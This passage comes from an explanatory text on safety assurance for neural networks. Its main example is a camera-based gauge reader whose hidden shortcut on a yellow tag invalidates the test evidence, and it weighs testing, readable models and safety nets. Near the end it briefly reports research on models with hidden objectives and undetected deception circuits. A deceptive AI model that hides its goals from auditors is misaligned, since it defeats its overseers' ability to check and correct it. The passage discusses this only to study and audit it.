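A network could also learn a dangerous shortcut, which is to follow the needle up to about 11 bar and report anything higher only when the image also shows a yellow tag. The pressure hardly ever passes 11 bar in ordinary operation, so all the training images above that level come from inspections, when engineers raise the pressure on purpose and hang a yellow tag on the gauge. The network would get every test image from these files right but miss every real emergency, because the gauge would have no tag.

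The top claim is that when the pressure passes 12.5 bar, the system turns off the burner within ten seconds on at least 99 of 100 occasions. The context is this gauge, this camera position, the plant's normal lighting and one named version of the network and its software. The case also assumes that the gauge works, because if the needle sticks at 8 bar, even a network that reads it perfectly will report 8 bar.

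| Sub-claim | Evidence | What the evidence cannot support |
|---|---|---|
| The system catches dangerous pressures under test conditions | Tests: 300 separate pressure rises at inspections, all caught | A failure rate below about 1%, or any rate under other conditions |
| The network calculates the pressure from the needle's angle | Diagnosis: features for the needle's tip and pivot, and a formula that predicts the network's readings to within 0.2 bar on new images | The absence of other routes that matter only on rare images |
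| Nothing else in view shifts the reading by more than 0.3 bar | Intervention test: 400 ordinary images to which testers added a tag, a lamp, a reflection or a pipe | Cues nobody tried, and effects at pressures the 400 images do not cover |
| If the needle is unreadable, the system turns off the burner | Monitor: rejected 95 of 100 photographs with steam, dirt or glare on the glass | Protection against a wrong reading of a clear photograph |

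The formula converts the needle's true angle into a pressure. If the network can differ from the formula's result by up to 0.2 bar, and other objects can shift the reading by up to another 0.3 bar, the reading is at most 0.5 bar too low. A true pressure of 12.5 bar therefore gives a reading of at least 12 bar, which still leaves a margin of 1.5 bar.

Only the tests give direct evidence of the failure rate. The diagnosis and the intervention test give the assessor a reason to expect the same rate in an emergency, because they suggest that the differences between an inspection and an emergency do not affect the reading. The assessor might also use them to support a prior belief in the Bayesian calculation, but they cannot lower the test's 1% figure by themselves.

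The camera takes 86,400 photographs a day, so if the monitor wrongly rejected one in 10,000, the burner would stop about nine times a day. Before stopping the burner, the program could wait for five rejections in a row, which takes five seconds and still meets the ten-second limit.

Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can We Trust Deep Neural Networks?*, measured a similar trade-off on real data. They built a check for networks that look for surface defects on electrical parts. It compares two heatmaps of the image, one showing what supports a particular answer and one showing everything the network responded to. If the pattern of overlap suggests a missed defect, the check flags the part. One network had missed 19 defects. The check flagged 10 of them, along with 64 of the 887 good parts the network had passed. Flagging the network's low-confidence answers found only 2 of the 19.

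Dong and colleagues then made the check more sensitive by altering each image slightly to bring out possible defects. On a second network, it flagged all 14 defects the network had missed, but also 631 of 881 good parts. A gauge monitor with so many false alarms would keep the plant permanently shut. Fourteen successes are also compatible with a miss rate of up to 19%, so even with that many false alarms, the result is not strong evidence that the check catches everything.

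### A finding that defeats the argument

Suppose a reviewer notices that the testers added tags to ordinary photographs but never removed one from a gauge at high pressure. She attaches the gauge to a hand pump, raises the pressure to 13 bar with no tag on the gauge, and photographs it in the usual light. The network reads 11.2 bar. When she puts the tag back on, it reads 13 bar.

The original intervention test missed this because the network combines two cues. The tag matters only when the needle is already above 11 bar, so adding one at 8 bar changes nothing. None of the 400 edited images showed a needle above 11 bar.

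This single result contradicts the third sub-claim and shows that the diagnosis left out a route. It also makes the tests irrelevant to emergencies, because all 300 pressure rises happened with a tag on the gauge, unlike in an emergency. Every figure in the test report is still correct, but the 95% upper limit on the failure rate in use rises from 1% to 100%. The monitor does not help, because the photograph is clear and the needle is easy to see.

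Leaving a yellow tag on the gauge permanently might work, but the plant's protection against an explosion would then depend on nobody removing it. A sound repair is to photograph the gauge on the pump without tags, at all pressures and in all the usual lighting, and retrain the network. The developers then need to diagnose and test the network again. They should also list everything else that changes during an inspection, such as extra lamps or people standing nearby, because the network could have learned those cues from the same training images.

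### Other ways to spend the money

A diagnosis takes time that the plant could spend on something else. Suppose it would take an engineer 20 working days, and that the engineer can stage and record 24 pressure rises a day with the hand pump. The same 20 days would allow 480 tests, enough to support an upper limit of about 0.6% on the miss rate if the system caught them all. Tests done without tags would also expose the shortcut on the first morning.

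More testing is therefore the better choice for the gauge, where realistic demands are easy to stage and a reference gauge on the pump gives the correct reading. It would be a poor choice if the target were one failure in 100,000, because the 300,000 pressure rises needed would take 12,500 working days. It also works less well for X-rays, because testers would have to wait for patients.

Developers could instead use a model that people can read directly. In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that they should do this for high-stakes decisions rather than build opaque models and explain them afterwards. She reasoned that an explanation that matched an opaque model perfectly would make the model unnecessary, so any useful explanation must be wrong somewhere. She also disputed the common belief that readable models are less accurate. For example, a few rules about age and past offences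 predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary score used in American courts.

The same year, the philosopher Alex London argued instead that careful evidence of accuracy should count for more than an explanation, because doctors routinely use treatments that work for reasons nobody fully understands. The X-ray classifiers show the risk in relying on such evidence, since their accuracy seemed well established until someone tested them at a different hospital.

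Rudin's rules about rearrest also start from quantities people already understand, such as age, while an image network starts from pixels. Researchers have built image networks that support an answer by showing similar parts of stored pictures. But Adrian Hoffmann and colleagues found in 2021 that such a network can rate two parts as similar because of features a person cannot see, such as traces of image compression, so a design that looks readable still needs checking.

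For the gauge, a readable program is quite practical. It can find the dark needle with ordinary image processing, measure its angle θ clockwise from straight down, and calculate

pressure = 16 × (θ − 45°)/270°.

At 247.5°, this gives 12 bar. The program passes Ward and Habli's suggested test for transparency, which is whether a person could work out the same output from the same input in reasonable time. Glare might still make it miss the needle, but a tag could affect the result only by hiding the needle or being mistaken for it, and a reviewer could look for both. If ordinary image processing proved too fragile, a network could mark the needle's two ends and leave the calculation to the formula. The program could then draw the ends on the photograph for anyone to check. If the plant can fit an electronic pressure sensor, it doesn't need the camera.

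A readable model is better whenever it does the job well enough. Developers have so far relied on networks to find disease in X-rays because nobody can write down adequate rules.

The third alternative is a *safety net*, in which stored corrections override a collision-avoidance network wherever it disagrees with a reference table. This replaces most of the argument about learning with an exhaustive check. Christensen and colleagues argue that it meets EASA's requirement for a generalisation bound because the combined system makes no errors on the table's entries. They also train the network on the whole table, since there are no other entries to generalise to.

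The network's quality then affects only how much memory the system needs, because a worse network would need more corrections. Christensen and colleagues' system for vertical manoeuvres takes up about 223 megabytes, and the corrections account for 99.4% of that.

An assurance case would need to state the guarantee's limits. In flight, the software rounds each encounter to the nearest entry, whereas the original tables blend the values of neighbouring entries, so the two can give different advice for encounters that fall between entries. The tested tables are also much smaller than a real system would need. Each part of the horizontal system has 53,792 entries, and Christensen and colleagues estimate that covering the full operating range would take about 1.2 billion. They argue that the method satisfies EASA's objectives, but their argument is not an approval by EASA.

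A safety net is the better choice when a complete and trusted table exists but is too large for the hardware. No such table can exist for camera images, because even a black-and-white picture of 10 by 10 pixels has about 10³⁰ versions. The plant can still override the network with a pressure switch that turns off the burner without using the camera. This resembles the two-channel design that Littlewood and Rushby analysed, and it would probably improve safety more than any amount of work on the network.

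Diagnosis is worth the effort mainly where these alternatives are inadequate. It would be hard to justify for the gauge, but the landing network is a good candidate because real approaches in bad weather are expensive to stage, nobody has a table of all runway images, and no short set of rules finds a runway reliably. A diagnosis can also suggest cues to test that nobody on the project had thought of.

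### The dispute over mechanistic evidence

Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu (2025), of the company Lexsi Labs, want mechanistic evidence to play a much larger part. *Interpretability as Alignment* calls it a foundation for audits, certification, insurance and procurement. They argue that tests of behaviour can show that a model complies with a rule, but not whether it does so for acceptable reasons. Interventions on a circuit give causal evidence that an outside party can reproduce. A certifier could repeat the same interventions on each new version of a model, and an insurer could examine how robust its safety-critical circuits are.

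These are proposals for what certifiers and insurers could do. Sengupta and colleagues acknowledge that the necessary tools, training and institutions do not exist at scale. They also worry about "explanation theater", their term for a model explanation that is compelling but fails under scrutiny. An audit that accepted such an explanation would make an unsafe model look as if it had been checked.

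Barez and colleagues consider it "largely untested" whether understanding a model's mechanism makes it safer. They warn above all of false confidence. If analysts examine 30% of a model's computation and find no circuit for deception, one may still lie in the other 70%, and analysts usually can't tell what share they have covered. They also point out that the effort could go to other work. Training one kind of dictionary for a model with nine billion weights can take thousands of GPU-hours, and behavioural safeguards may reduce risk sooner.

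They still expect mechanistic analysis to be indispensable in the near term for finding failures that behavioural tests miss. The disagreement is largely about whether an hour spent examining a network's internals finds more than an hour of behavioural testing, and there is little direct evidence on that. Barez and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI agents investigating other models gained no clear advantage from a tool that puts activations into words.

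A 2025 Anthropic exercise seems to support the opposite conclusion. The company trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to work out what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only prompt the model, did not. But the successful teams also searched the training data and tested the model's behaviour, so the result does not show how much they gained from studying its internals. A fairer comparison would give two groups the same data and hours, let only one study the network's internals, and count how many planted shortcuts each group finds.

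Barez and colleagues' most useful advice for anyone writing a case now is to state the coverage of an analysis inside the claim. The gauge case claimed that nothing else in view shifts the reading, but the evidence showed only that a tag, a lamp, a reflection and a pipe had little effect at ordinary pressures. If the claim had included those limits, any reader would have asked what happens above 11 bar.
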